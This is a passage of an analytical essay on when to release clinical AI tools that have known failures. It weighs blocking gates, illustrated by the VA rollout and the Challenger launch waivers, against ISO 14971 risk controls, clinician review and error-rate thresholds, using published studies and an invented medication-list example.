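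A clean list can also make people too confident. In January 2021, almost three months after the first report of lost orders, VA assured GAO that it had launched the system "with no patient safety issues". In April 2022, the programme's executive director told Congress that she did not believe there was any evidence of harm to patients, although VA's health service had told senior leaders about such harm in late 2021.

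Supporters of blocking can fairly reply that VA would hardly have done better by launching with 17 critical findings open, and that it needed wider testing and a trial with real users as well as the rule. GAO seems to agree. In the testimony that closed the two recommendations on test findings, Harris listed a third as not implemented, which called for an independent assessment of how well the system serves its users in practice. But supporters who reply this way concede that a blocking rule protects patients only from failures that somebody has found and graded correctly.

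A rule that allows no open high-severity failures is also hard to apply to language models, because testers who run enough cases will probably always find one. The rule could block every version or reward the team that tests least. One possible solution, based on GAO's second condition, is to allow release once a control contains the failure. For the methotrexate entry, that control would be the proposed pharmacist rule, and someone in favour of blocking would insist on testing it first. This should be quick, since testers can give it lists with the wrong dose directly instead of waiting for the model to make the mistake.

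### How waivers wore down a launch rule

The space shuttle program is a well-known example of a blocking rule kept on paper and ignored in practice. The shuttle's booster rockets had joints sealed by two rubber O-rings, the second a backup for the first. In June 1985 engineers took apart a nozzle joint that had flown in April and found that hot gas had eroded the first ring so badly that it had never sealed. The gas had also begun to erode the backup. Lawrence Mulloy, the booster project manager at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, responded by imposing a "launch constraint".

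The 1986 report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident quotes a Marshall rule that amounts to a release gate with a narrow exception. A serious open problem blocked launches until engineers had resolved it or there was sufficient reason to conclude that it would not occur on the coming flight.

Mulloy then waived the constraint for six flights in a row, five of which came back with erosion or signs of heat at the booster seals. He told the Commission that a constraint obliged the project to present its latest data before each flight and show that the damage was within its experience. That test is much weaker than Marshall's definition. Repeated damage is good reason to expect more, but on Mulloy's reading each repeat made the damage more familiar and so easier to accept. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, compared this reasoning to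 Russian roulette.

NASA's procedures required Marshall to report launch constraints to the managers above it. The Commission found that the senior officials who approved Challenger's last flight didn't know about the constraint or the waivers. It thought they were highly unlikely to have launched if they had known all the facts.

In December 1985 Marshall asked its contractor, Morton Thiokol, to close long-open problems. Thiokol requested closure of the O-ring problems while its engineers were still working on a repair. When the Commission asked Brian Russell, a Thiokol manager, why he had proposed this, he answered, "Because I was asked to do it." On 23 January 1986 somebody marked the entry closed. Mulloy called this a mistake and blamed it for the constraint's absence from the readiness review. But the top-level review had taken place eight days earlier, on 15 January, when the record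 showed only that Thiokol's request had arrived. Challenger launched on 28 January with no waiver on record, and all seven people aboard died.

The constraint covered the nozzle joint, but the joint that failed was a different type, between two segments of the rocket. Marshall had a separate entry for erosion in that type of joint, marked since March 1984 as not a constraint on launches. Obeying the constraint would have kept Challenger on the ground, but because of a related fault in the nozzle joint. Registers for clinical AI can have the same gap. If testers have opened an entry only for methotrexate, a team might block release over that drug and overlook others that patients take weekly.

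### Getting past the gate by changing the grade

If somebody lowers an entry's grade, the version meets the gate and needs no waiver.

VA's severity scale made it easy to downgrade a finding, because a critical finding differed from a high-severity one only in having no acceptable workaround. Once users accepted a workaround, VA could defer a finding it would otherwise have had to close. GAO raised no objection to the 47 workarounds in use at the Spokane launch, and they may all have been sound. But the rating depended heavily on what counted as "acceptable", and the people deciding that knew the launch date, which could have influenced their judgment.

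Using the same scale, the team with the methotrexate entry could count the clinician's check of every list as a workaround and defer the entry. The model would still be just as likely to write the wrong dose, and nobody would have measured how many wrong drafts clinicians catch.

People can also go on using a lower grade after the official one has risen. In December 1982, after tests showed that the backup O-ring might not seal, Marshall raised the booster joint from criticality 1R (parts with a backup) to criticality 1 (parts without one). The new grade conflicted with a NASA requirement for backups, which headquarters waived in March 1983, less than a week before the next flight. Two officials told the Commission that the purpose was to let the flight go ahead, but the man who signed the waiver denied this. Many people never took in that the grade had risen. Several documents at Marshall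 and Thiokol still listed the joint as 1R long afterwards, and managers went on arguing that the backup would work.

A strict gate may also discourage people from recording failures, because an entry can stop a release. The worst erosion that engineers ever found on the primary O-ring of a recovered booster segment joint occurred on the shuttle's second flight, in 1981. NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center did not enter it in its problem tracking system, though there is no evidence that anyone left it out to avoid delaying a launch.

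### Making the rule harder to evade

Supporters of blocking usually propose independent grading, expiry dates on waivers and named signatories as safeguards. The shuttle's history suggests that all three need to be stricter than they first sound.

Independent grading would prevent the people who want to release from setting the severity grade. Mulloy could both impose the constraint and waive it, so only his own later judgement could hold him to it. In a clinical AI register, someone outside the project should have to approve any reduction in severity, and only on new evidence about the harm itself. A workaround would not qualify, because it leaves the harm as bad as before. Closing an entry needs the same protection, because independent grading is of little use if a clerk can remove an entry by mistake.

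Expiry dates alone would not have helped much. Each of Mulloy's waivers covered one flight, so in effect it expired, and he renewed it. Renewal has to become harder each time, for instance by requiring new test results and the approval of someone more senior. The rules could also allow only one renewal, after which the team would have to repair the failure, contain it or withdraw the version.

A waiver should also state what errors to expect while it is in force. If the practices used version 2.5 for a month without the pharmacist rule, the tool would process about 3,300 letters at the rates in the example, and about one draft would wrongly list methotrexate as a daily drug. A signatory who sees this estimate may well decide that the rule can be ready sooner.

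Mulloy and a Thiokol manager both signed the certificate that Challenger's boosters were ready to fly, but the certificate did not mention the O-rings. It therefore recorded who had approved the flight without recording what risk they had accepted. Signatories should instead sign the register entry, next to the description of the failure and the harm it could do. One signatory should be senior enough to stop the release and should not be responsible for its schedule. Another should be a clinician from the deployer, whose patients would bear the risk.

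Waivers remain necessary even with these safeguards. Suppose practices already use a version with three potentially fatal errors, and the manufacturer offers a new one that fixes two of them. A rule with no exceptions would block the new version because of the third error and leave patients exposed to all three. A waiver would be right if withdrawing the tool altogether would do more harm than releasing the new version. The register entry should name the version being replaced so that later readers can see why someone signed the waiver.

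## The case for releasing with known failures under control

Medical device makers and their regulators mostly follow a different rule, which doesn't require a waiver to release a product with a known failure. They argue that all software has defects and that delay also harms patients, so a known failure should block a release only when its residual risk is too high for the product's benefit. On this view, version 2.5 of the hypothetical medication tool could go live with the methotrexate entry unresolved, as long as a reliable safeguard stops the wrong drafts from reaching patients.

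FDA asks manufacturers for a list of the defects they have decided not to fix. Giese (2025), in *Unresolved Anomalies*, warns that if the list for a complex product is empty, FDA may doubt that the company looks hard enough for defects. Giese, a consultant who has worked on more than 35 diagnostic devices, suggests adding the number of defects the team has already fixed.

The harm from delay is harder to show, because patients who go without a tool do not appear in its test results. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a physician review of 1,469 visit records from clinics in Kenya where clinicians could ask a language model for advice. In 547 of the records (37%), the physicians found a safety concern in what the clinician had written before asking the model. In 137, they judged the possible harm severe or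 life-threatening. Withholding the model would not have prevented any of these mistakes.

### The ISO 14971 sequence

ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, turns this view into a procedure. FDA's guidance on device software describes the steps and refers manufacturers to the standard for details.

1. **Criteria.** Before it evaluates any risk, the manufacturer writes down which individual risks it will accept and how it will judge all the remaining risks together.
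2. **Analysis.** It lists the known and foreseeable hazards, works out how each could come to harm somebody, and estimates the risk and the severity of the harm. Foreseeable misuse counts, including the unintentional kind.
3. **First evaluation.** It compares each risk with the criteria and decides whether to reduce it.
4. **Control.** Its first choice should be to change the design so that the dangerous situation cannot arise. Its second is a protective measure, such as a check that halts the output or an alarm that lets the user step in. Information for safety, which means warnings and training, comes last.
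5. **Verification.** It shows that each control is in place and that the control actually reduces the risk. It also checks whether the control has created a new hazard.
6. **Residual risk.** It compares what remains with the criteria. If a residual risk is still unacceptable and no further control is possible, it can write a benefit-risk analysis to show that the benefits of using the device outweigh that risk.

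The medication tool could have a control of each kind. A design change could leave the methotrexate frequency blank so that the clinician has to fill it in from the letter. The proposed rule that holds back a list for a pharmacist is a protective measure. A line in the manual telling clinicians to take care with methotrexate is information for safety. This is the weakest of the three because it works only if somebody remembers it at the right moment.

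Benefit comes into the decision last. At 40,000 letters a year, version 2.5 would produce about 800 fewer faulty lists than version 2.4. That is a large benefit, but it doesn't excuse leaving out a control that the manufacturer could build in a fortnight. The NHS matrix sets much the same condition for its level 3 risks.

Supporters of a blocking rule can object that the manufacturer writes the criteria and also gains from the release. Setting the criteria in advance helps, as it does with a release gate, and FDA can read them in the submission. But criteria set in advance can still be lenient, and the sequence includes no limit on the number of deaths or injuries.

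### Known defects at release

A second international standard, IEC 62304, covers how manufacturers develop and maintain medical device software. Its clause on release, 5.8, deals with known defects. According to a summary by the consultancy OpenRegulatory, the manufacturer must finish its testing and other planned work, record how it built the version, archive it, and document and evaluate the "residual anomalies", the defects that remain. Evaluating them means deciding, for each one, whether the software is safe to release with it. OpenRegulatory advises doing a risk analysis for each and adding it to the product's risk table.

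The clause, as OpenRegulatory describes it, does not limit the number of remaining defects. IntuitionLabs' *IEC 62304 Edition 2* (2026) lists the standard's second edition as still a draft, and manufacturers cannot yet claim to conform to it.

FDA defines an anomaly as any departure from the behaviour that user needs, requirements, specifications, design documents or standards would lead one to expect. An anomaly is "unresolved" if the manufacturer has decided not to fix it because of a judgement about risk. For each one, FDA recommends that the manufacturer provide:

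- a description of the anomaly
- how somebody discovered it and, where possible, its root cause
- an evaluation of its effect on the device's safety and effectiveness, including how operators use the device and other human factors
- the outcome of that evaluation
- the reason, based on risk, for not fixing it, consistent with the manufacturer's risk management plan.

FDA also suggests classifying each defect under a standard scheme. Where appropriate, the manufacturer should tell users about any workaround and mention those notices in its submission. GAO accepted a similar arrangement for VA's deferred findings at Spokane.

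FDA's list suits conventional software better than language models. In *Final Guidance* (2023), a webinar on the guidance, FDA staff acknowledged that commenters on the draft had seen few recommendations for AI. One unresolved question is whether an occasional wrong output counts as a defect. Giese advises that once a team has reduced a risk as far as is appropriate and the controls work, the remaining risk is an expected limitation of the design and does not normally belong on FDA's list. A manufacturer could make the same argument about a model that makes errors in 2% of the lists it produces.

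That argument is hard to make for the methotrexate error under FDA's definition. Clinicians need the list to match the letter, and a list that shows a weekly dose as daily does not. One of Giese's own examples, a heart-monitoring algorithm that sometimes labels an abnormal type of beat as normal, also counts against the argument.

His examples also show how a manufacturer might explain a decision not to fix something. In one entry, an image viewer occasionally displays scans with light and dark reversed. The reasons for not fixing it are that it affects 0.1% of images, users can see it immediately and they can reload the image. Five of his six entries ask the user to do something, such as checking the signal by eye or confirming that a note has been saved. Relying on the user is sensible for a reversed scan, which looks wrong to anyone trained to read one. Users are less likely to notice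 an error such as "Methotrexate 10 mg once daily", because it looks like any other line on a medication list.

### Two justifications for the methotrexate entry

In the invented example, the team first improves the pharmacist rule. A rule that matches the word "daily" would miss "every morning", so the new version holds back any methotrexate line that does not clearly state a weekly dose. The rule is ordinary code, so the same line always gives the same result. Testers then run it on 300 lists with a wrong or missing frequency, using every wording, abbreviation and brand name they can think of, and the rule stops all 300.

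The manufacturer could now write one justification that relies on this check and another that relies on clinicians alone:

| What FDA asks for | With the dose-frequency check | With clinician review alone |
|---|---|---|
| Description | Version 2.5 sometimes writes weekly methotrexate as daily | The same |
| Discovery and cause | Testers found it in 3 of 240 drafts in round 3; the model may carry "once daily" over from neighbouring lines | The same |
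| Effect on safety, including how people use the tool | A patient who took the drug daily could die. The software holds the list, and a pharmacist who knows why compares it with the letter | A patient who took the drug daily could die. The clinician checks every list but gets no prompt, and this error turns up about once in 2,700 lists |
| Outcome | Acceptable: the check stopped all 300 faulty lists | Unknown: nobody has measured how many wrong drafts clinicians catch |
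| Reason for not fixing it | The prompt that worked in version 2.4 does not work reliably with the newer model. The check contains the error during the repair, and going back to 2.4 would mean about 800 more faulty lists a year | The error is rare, and clinicians are responsible for the final list |

Suppose the manufacturer's plan accepts no more than one wrong methotrexate list in a patient's record every two years, or 0.5 a year. Version 2.5 would produce about 15 wrong drafts a year. In testing, the check stopped all 300 wrong drafts, a result that would have had less than a 5% chance of occurring if the check missed more than 1% of them. At a miss rate of 1%, about 0.15 wrong drafts a year would get past it. If the pharmacist also wrongly approved one held draft in 50, that would add 0.3, for a total of 0.45 a year, just within the limit. Clinicians working alone would have to catch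 about 97% of the wrong drafts to do as well.

The first figure depends on how closely the testers' wordings match what the model writes. The check may also create new problems, which FDA asks manufacturers to look for. If the check holds the whole list, it also delays the patient's five other drugs, possibly over a weekend when the practice has no pharmacist. Holding only the methotrexate line would avoid most of this delay.

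The second justification has a more basic problem than the missing catch rate. It relies on an instruction to check the list, which is information for safety, the last resort in the sequence of controls, when a better control is available. The manufacturer therefore cannot claim that further control is impossible and go on to weigh the benefits. If nobody could build the better control, the benefits would be relevant and the catch rate would matter a great deal.

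With the check in place, the register should show F-014 as deferred, not closed, because the model still makes the mistake and anyone who later switches off the check would need to know that. Each of Giese's six entries lists the release planned to fix it, which is good practice for deferred entries too. A promised repair is more useful if the manufacturer can release it quickly, and FDA can authorise some planned changes in advance.

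### Does clinician review count as a control?

Most drafting tools rely on somebody checking the draft. Researchers at Imperial College London, for instance, designed a tool that drafts hospital discharge summaries so that a clinician reviews and edits each one before signing it off. If this review counts as a control, nearly every failure in such a tool is already under control, and a manufacturer could defer any entry on the register by citing the clinician's review.

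FDA's requirement to verify that a control reduces the risk is a reasonable test. When the control is clinician review, this means finding out what clinicians do when the output is wrong. The Kenyan study can help with that.

The study took place at 16 clinics that Penda Health, a private social enterprise, runs in and around Nairobi. Most of the staff are clinical officers, who are not physicians but can diagnose and prescribe independently. When clinicians pressed a button in the patient's record, the software sent the notes to GPT-4o and showed its advice during the visit, which they were free to ignore. Between July and September 2024 they used the tool in 36,670 of 78,366 consultations. Agweyu and colleagues took a random sample of visits in which clinicians had asked for the most detailed form of advice. Kenyan physicians, who had half a day's training for the task, compared the notes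 from before and after the advice.

The physicians judged 115 of the 1,469 responses (7.8%) potentially harmful. They considered 37 of these a major safety concern and 78 a minor one. Clinicians then responded as follows:

| What the clinician appeared to do with the harmful advice | Cases |
|---|---|
| Adopted it fully | 25 (22%) |
| Adopted it partly | 42 (37%) |
| Did not act on it | 48 (42%) |

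Follow-up reviews found no patient harmed as a result. But clinicians followed 58% of the harmful advice, at least in part, and only 22% of the beneficial advice, whereas a working control would lead them to follow the beneficial advice more often.

The 58% may understate how well review worked. The researchers audited the major cases and found that most were omissions. In some, the model had endorsed a wrong treatment already in the clinician's notes. A clinician who left those notes unchanged was keeping their own mistake, and checking the model's answer was unlikely to reveal it. One evaluator also contributed 10 of the 37 major cases. And because the study was retrospective, the researchers could not ask clinicians why they had or hadn't changed their notes.

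The same records can also support release. The model's advice led clinicians to remove or reduce a risk in their own notes in 118 visits (67 fully and 51 partly), while harmful advice reached the final notes in 67 visits. So patients may have been better off with a flawed tool and weak review than with no tool. But these counts don't separate mild risks from fatal ones, and the study had no comparison group. A team could use this study to argue that a tool's benefits outweigh its harms, but not that clinician review keeps those harms under control.

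Checking a medication list is easier than judging medical advice because the right answer is in the letter. If clinicians in the invented practices nevertheless let through 58% of the wrong methotrexate drafts, about nine a year would reach patients' records. Even if they caught 90%, 1.5 a year would get through, three times the manufacturer's limit.

### The London diabetes record

Noticing an error is not always enough, as a case in London shows. *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses* (Nolan, 2025) reports that a healthy man in his mid-twenties received a letter inviting him to an eye screening for people with diabetes, which he did not have. At a routine blood test the next day, the nurse questioned the diagnosis, and together they found a summary in his record written by Annie, an AI tool made by Anima Health.

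The summary listed the patient as having type 2 diabetes and chest pain from probable heart disease, and included a list of medicines with doses. It named its source as "Health Hospital" on "456 Care Road" in "Health City". The patient had actually been to hospital with severe tonsillitis around that time.

His practice required a person to review every document before filing it. Matthew Noble, a doctor who spoke for the NHS, told Fortune that the medical summariser who reviewed the document had spotted the mistake and begun to correct it, but was distracted and accidentally saved the original version. He called it "a one-off case of human error". Another NHS employee told Fortune that such errors are fairly inevitable when an AI system produces completely inaccurate summaries.

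The employee's point fits the ISO 14971 sequence better. A manufacturer can foresee that someone distracted at a busy practice will save the wrong version, so the risk analysis should include that mistake and the software should make it harder to make. Anima Health did not answer Fortune's questions, so it isn't clear what the company had planned for.

Clinician review can also affect how strictly a regulator treats a product. Annie was registered in the UK as a Class I device, a low-risk category. According to Nolan, a clinician has to review the output of a Class I device before anyone acts on it. Brendan Delaney, a professor of medical informatics and a general practitioner, told Fortune that most comparable tools in common use were in Class I and that some belonged in the stricter Class 2a. Anima was applying for Class 2a at the time. If review is weaker than regulators assume, some of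 these tools have had less scrutiny than they should have.

More recent reports suggest that the London case was not unique. The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* reports a warning from Healthwatch England, the statutory patient watchdog, that patients are often the ones who notice such errors. An AI scribe led one patient to believe they had demyelination, a form of nerve damage, by leaving "null" out of the test result "null demyelination". These reports show that clinicians' review can miss an error that reverses a diagnosis. They can't be used to estimate how often review fails, because they exclude errors that clinicians catch before filing.

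### When review can work

People who favour release argue, with good reason, that review might do much better if teams designed it properly, measured it and used it only for things people can check. In the London case, the software let users lose a half-corrected summary with one wrong click, and in Kenya the tool was not designed to make harmful advice easier to spot.

Good design makes it easy to act safely. Software like Annie could save each correction as the reviewer makes it, or file a new diagnosis only after the reviewer has accepted it beside the matching text from the letter. The medication tool could show the letter's wording next to each drug. Leaving the methotrexate frequency blank would be a stronger safeguard, because the clinician would have to type "weekly" and could not approve "daily" through inattention.

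Measuring how well clinicians catch wrong drafts requires planned tests, because 15 wrong drafts a year among 40,000 lists are too few to learn much from. In a practice run kept separate from real records, the team could mix 100 wrong methotrexate drafts into a few thousand ordinary lists and count how many the clinicians catch. If they caught 90, the true rate would probably lie between 83% and 94%, below the 97% the manufacturer needs. Clinicians would also have to work at their normal speed without knowing which drug the test concerns, or the result would show only that they can find the error when they are looking for it.

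Some failures are very hard for any reviewer to catch. A clinician can compare one frequency with a letter in seconds, but finding a drug missing from the draft means reading the whole letter, which is the work the practice bought the tool to avoid. In 37 of the harmful responses in Kenya, the model had omitted a critical possible diagnosis, so the screen showed nothing for the clinician to reject. A register should therefore accept "clinician review" as the control for an omission only if the team can show that reviewers go back to the source.

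Review also takes time. An extra 30 seconds on each of 40,000 lists a year adds up to about 333 hours, which the practices would have to provide. The AI and Digital Regulations Service explains that ISO 14971 does not require manufacturers to show deployers their risk files, although they must disclose the residual risks in the labelling, manual or instructions. In England, where DCB0129 applies, deployers can also ask for the safety case report, which lists any controls the manufacturer has handed over to them. A practice that finds "clinician review" on that list should ask what share of wrong drafts clinicians caught in testing, and how long they had for each one.

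## The case for judging a version by error rates and thresholds

A practice that asks what share of wrong drafts its clinicians catch is already measuring a rate. Some people would base the whole release decision on rates. In their view, a single failure is weak evidence about a statistical system, because any such system will fail somewhere if testers run enough cases. They would rather know how often a version fails, how serious the failures are and how the version compares with the alternatives.

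The invented example shows how much a blocking rule can reward light testing. Version 2.5 makes the methotrexate error about once in 2,700 letters. A team that tests 400 ordinary letters once each therefore has about a 14% chance of seeing it, while a team that tests 10,000 has about a 98% chance. A limit on the error rate does not penalise the second team for testing more.

### Expected harm

Suppose a tool writes 50,000 notes a year and 0.1% of them contain a severe error. That is 50 notes, and the harm they do depends on what happens next:

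*Expected serious harms = notes × severe error rate × share of errors nobody catches × chance that an uncaught error causes serious harm*

If clinicians miss one error in ten, five of the 50 stay in patients' records. If one in five of those injures somebody, the tool causes an average of one serious injury a year. Teams can measure the error rate by testing, but they often have to guess what share of errors clinicians will miss and what share of those will injure someone. The Kenyan clinicians followed 58% of harmful advice at least in part, which suggests that guesses about how many errors clinicians catch can be far too optimistic.

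Comparing two versions also requires deciding how much worse a severe error is than a minor one. Suppose version A makes minor errors in 2% of notes and severe ones in 0.1%, while version B makes minor errors in 1% and severe ones in 0.2%. Over 50,000 notes, B makes 500 fewer minor errors and 50 more severe ones. B makes fewer errors in total, 600 to A's 1,050, but A is better if a severe error counts for more than ten minor ones. Wu and colleagues build such weights into their benchmark's score. Testing can't determine these weights, so clinicians and patients have to debate them beforehand.

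### How AEGIS decides

*AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026) turns this approach into a full set of decision rules for models that a manufacturer retrains repeatedly as new patient data arrive. US and EU rules let manufacturers specify such changes in advance, but Afdideh and colleagues argue that neither set explains which measurements should decide whether an update goes ahead.

AEGIS uses three sets of data. The training set grows with each update. The "golden" set never changes, and nobody may use it for training or tuning, so every version is tested on the same data. The "drifting" set is the newest batch, which testers use to check whether the incoming patients have changed before it joins the training set.

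At each update, or iteration, the rules give one of four decisions about the new version. A separate alarm covers the version already in use. The conditions use these symbols:

- G is the new version's score on the golden set, P is the previous version's, and R is the score of the first approved version, which stays fixed.
- F is the floor, the lowest acceptable score, and τ is the tolerance for each comparison.
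- D is the drift score, the share of input features whose values have shifted. T is a score for fairness and explainability, with T₀ as its minimum.
- N and M are the live version's scores on the newest batch and on the golden set. A is the floor for the alarm.
- ∨ means "or" and ∧ means "and".

| Output | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Reject | The new version is below the floor on any safety metric | G < F on any safety metric |
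| Clinical review | It is only just above the floor, or clearly worse than the first approved version | (F ≤ G < F + τ) ∨ (R − G > τ) |
| Conditional approval | The incoming data show a minor shift, or the fairness and explainability score is low | (D in the minor range) ∨ (T < T₀) |
| Approve | The new version passes every check, including one against the previous version | (G ≥ R − τ) ∧ (G ≥ P) ∧ (D no higher than the minor range) ∧ (T ≥ T₀) |
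| Alarm | The live version is below its floor, does clearly worse on new data than on the golden set, or faces a major shift in the data | (N < A) ∨ (N ≤ M − τ) ∨ (D in the major range) |

The software checks the four decisions in order and returns the first that applies. A version must pass every check to be approved, and any failure stops or delays it. The alarm runs separately, so the software can approve a new version and raise an alarm about the live one, which is a reason to switch sooner. The worst result is a rejection with an alarm, because the live version looks unsafe and there is nothing to replace it with.

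### The sepsis demonstration

Afdideh and colleagues tried the rules on public intensive care records from 20,336 patients at one hospital. They set aside 4,067 patients as the golden set and trained a conventional classifier to identify patients with sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Sensitivity is the share of sepsis patients that the model flags, and specificity is the share of patients without sepsis that it leaves unflagged. The floor for sensitivity was 0.65. After the first version, they retrained the model ten times, adding data each time.

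| Iteration | New data | Sensitivity | Drift score | Decision | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | Same hospital | 0.723–0.753 | 0.000 | Approve | No |
| 6 | Half from a second hospital | 0.809 | 0.412 | Conditional approval | No |
| 7 | First hospital only | 0.702 | 0.000 | Clinical review | No |
| 8 | 100 records with extreme values | 0.697 | 1.000 | Approve | Yes |
| 9 | First hospital only | 0.824 | 0.029 | Approve | No |
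| 10 | 25,000 records with corrupted values and diagnoses | 0.428 | 1.000 | Reject | Yes |

This was a simulation with illustrative thresholds, and Afdideh and colleagues designed the last five batches to trigger particular decisions. The results therefore show that the rules can produce every output, but not that these thresholds would protect patients. A sensitivity floor of 0.65 lets the model miss up to 35% of sepsis cases. If sepsis is as common in the golden set as in the first training set (8.8%), about 357 of its patients have it, and a model could miss 124 of them without triggering a rejection.

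The approval at iteration 8 contradicts the published rules. The reference sensitivity was 0.723 and the tolerance was 0.015, so iteration 8, which scored 0.697, should have gone to clinical review, as iteration 7 did with a better score. Yet the published log records that iteration 8 passed every check. Writing the rules in symbols makes such a mistake easy to find if someone checks for it.

The shortfall that sent iteration 7 to review amounts to only seven or eight patients, which could easily be chance. Afdideh and colleagues recommend confidence intervals for samples below about 500 and consider the golden set large enough not to need them. But sensitivity depends only on the patients with sepsis, and the set probably has fewer than 500 of them.

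### What a good average can hide

A gate based on accuracy or AUROC would have approved the version rejected at iteration 10. That version flagged almost nobody, so its specificity was 0.999. If 8.8% of the patients had sepsis, its accuracy was about 94.9%, up from 91.5% for the first version, even though it missed about 204 sepsis patients instead of 99. Its AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it, was 0.912, well above the floor of 0.70.

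Average quality scores can mislead in the same way. *Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation of Initial Senior Physician Ward* (Zhu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) compared ward-round records for 256 patients with acute poisoning at a hospital in Shiyan, China. Two language models each wrote a record for every patient from earlier notes. Three senior emergency physicians graded these and the original physician-written records without knowing who had written them. They scored quality out of 25 and potential harm from 0 to 7, where 4 or more means potential for permanent harm or worse.

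| Written by | Mean quality | Mean harm | High-harm records |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 24.14 | 0.82 | 8 of 256 (3.1%) |
| GPT-5.1 | 23.30 | 0.71 | 5 of 256 (2.0%) |
| Physicians | 23.86 | 0.45 | 2 of 256 (0.8%) |

DeepSeek had both the best quality score and the most high-harm records. Mean harm was low in every group because the many harmless records outweighed a few dangerous ones. The high-harm errors included assigning critically ill patients a lower level of nursing care than they needed.

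The difference in high-harm records is less certain than Zhu and colleagues report. They describe it as statistically significant (P = .02) and the difference in mean harm as not significant (P = .38). But a standard test on their published counts gives a P value of about .16 for high-harm records, while one on their published means and standard deviations gives a value far below .001 for mean harm. Their figures are therefore stronger evidence of greater average harm in the models' records than of a higher rate of high-harm records.

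Counts this small generally make it hard to set a limit on severe errors. Clinicians would have to grade about 23,500 notes from each version to distinguish a severe-error rate of 0.2% from one of 0.1% (with 80% power at the 5% significance level). For a tool that writes 50,000 notes a year, that difference is 50 severe errors a year. Wu and colleagues make the related point that reviewing samples of output cannot systematically detect rare but severe failures.

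Language models could grade that many notes, but *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) cites a study by Nasser in which models acting as judges barely agreed on absolute scores, with a Krippendorff's alpha (an agreement score similar to kappa) of about 0.04. Each model was consistent with itself, though, so using one judge to compare two versions is safer than checking its scores against a fixed limit.

Some failures do not affect the usual measures. In the May 2026 preprint *RISED*, Bellibatlu ran further checks on a classifier with an AUROC of 0.961, using 2,000 synthetic patients. The high AUROC was expected because the outcome depended on the same features the model used. But small changes to the inputs, such as random noise, changed the model's yes-or-no answer for an average of 6.4% of patients, above the limit of 5%. Moving the cut-off for a "yes" changed the answer for up to 19.9%, above the limit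 of 10%. A check for differences between patient groups was inconclusive.

The cut-off failure is less alarming than it sounds. The share of changed answers exceeded 10% only when the cut-off moved from 0.50 to 0.25 or lower, or to 0.80 or higher, and a move of 0.05 changed only about 2% of answers. Bellibatlu also chose the limits and concedes that no published evidence links the 5% limit to harm. A comparison of three types of model is more persuasive, because their AUROCs were almost identical (0.955 to 0.963) but the input changes altered 1.9% of answers for one model and 6.4% for another. When Bellibatlu repeated the checks on three sets of real data, the cut-off check failed on all three, while the input check passed on the two larger sets.

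Bellibatlu's rule for borderline results is useful whatever the limits. A version passes only if the whole 95% confidence interval is within the limit, and fails only if the whole interval is outside it. Any other result is inconclusive and needs more testing. Version 2.5 had 3 wrong drafts in 240, which gives an estimate of 1.25% and an interval from about 0.4% to 3.6%. With a limit of 2%, the estimate alone would pass, but the interval extends past the limit, so the result would be inconclusive even without accounting for all 240 drafts coming from only 12 letters.

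### Floors and weighted totals

AEGIS rejects a version when any safety metric falls below its floor, however well the version scores on the others. People who judge versions by rates can therefore also have a blocking rule, applied to metrics rather than individual cases.

A minimum sensitivity requirement could have stopped one well-known failure. Bellibatlu cites a 2021 study of a sepsis tool from Epic, a health-records supplier, that was used at hundreds of US hospitals. The tool missed 67% of sepsis cases across 38,455 hospital stays. Epic has since revised it. The tool had passed internal benchmarks, so the requirement would have helped only if the hospitals had tested the tool on their own patients.

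Ontario's purchase of AI scribes, which write notes from recorded consultations, shows the risk of making accuracy a small part of a total score. The Office of the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) criticised how the province evaluated the scribes. According to Tech Newsday's *AI healthcare tools fabricate and miss critical patient information, Ontario auditors find*, the accuracy of medical notes made up 4% of a system's score, so a bidder whose notes were entirely wrong would have lost only four points out of 100. A presence in Ontario made up to 30% of the score.

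Ontario's 20 approved AI scribes all made errors in tests with two simulated consultations. *Your doctor's AI notetaker may be making things up, Ontario audit finds* reports that nine invented information about the patient, 12 recorded something incorrectly and 17 missed key details. Doctors who use the scribes told JMIR, a medical publisher, that the notes are accurate once a physician has reviewed them. A rule that blocked any scribe with an error would have left Ontario with none. A threshold for severe errors might have separated the better scribes from the worse ones, though two conversations are far too few to set one.

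Whether a floor catches the methotrexate error depends on how narrowly the team defines the metric. Version 2.5 gets 98% of lists fully right, which would meet a floor of 97%. Its rate of methotrexate errors across all letters is about 0.04%, which would meet a limit of 0.1%. But if the team measured methotrexate letters separately, only 98.75% of the drafts would have the right frequency, and the version would fail a floor of 99.5%. The narrowest metric would cover only letter 117, with a floor of 20 correct drafts out of 20, and the team would again be blocking on a single case.

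The disagreement with people who favour blocking is therefore partly about which failures need their own minimum threshold. A failure register can help the team decide. From an entry such as F-014, the team can identify a kind of error that the broad metrics would dilute and add a metric for it before the next evaluation round. A broad metric alone could also improve while new failures go unnoticed.

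### Choosing the comparator

A standard of perfection counts every failure against a version, which is close to the blocking rule. That standard is too strict for a language model's output in general, but reasonable for errors that ordinary code can prevent. For example, if a simple check can hold back every line that lists methotrexate as a daily dose, there is no need to tolerate any rate of that error.

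Comparing each version only with the one before it has the opposite weakness, because small losses add up. With a tolerance of 0.015, five updates could lower the sepsis model's sensitivity from 0.723 to 0.648 without any single update exceeding the tolerance. AEGIS guards against this by also comparing each version with the first approved one.

The previous version can also be too strict a standard. In a second demonstration, on brain tumour scans, Afdideh and colleagues required each version to match the latest approved one, with no tolerance. The seventh version scored 0.742 on a measure of overlap with an expert's outline, where 1 is perfect. The next five versions scored between 0.698 and 0.723 and were rejected, although they were above the absolute floor of 0.676. Those versions had trained on more scans taken before surgery, while the golden set held only scans taken after treatment.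 On new pre-surgery scans, their scores reached 0.931, against 0.892 for the seventh version. The rejections might suit a hospital that mostly follows up treated patients but not one that plans first operations.

Supporters of release often prefer to compare AI with clinicians, who also make mistakes. In the poisoning study, physicians invented about as many facts as the models did, with 0.28 per record compared with 0.24 and 0.26. One physician recorded blood pressure drugs that the patient had not received. But the physicians made fewer errors overall, with 1.38 per record compared with 2.31 for GPT-5.1 and 2.56 for DeepSeek, mainly because the models left out more information.

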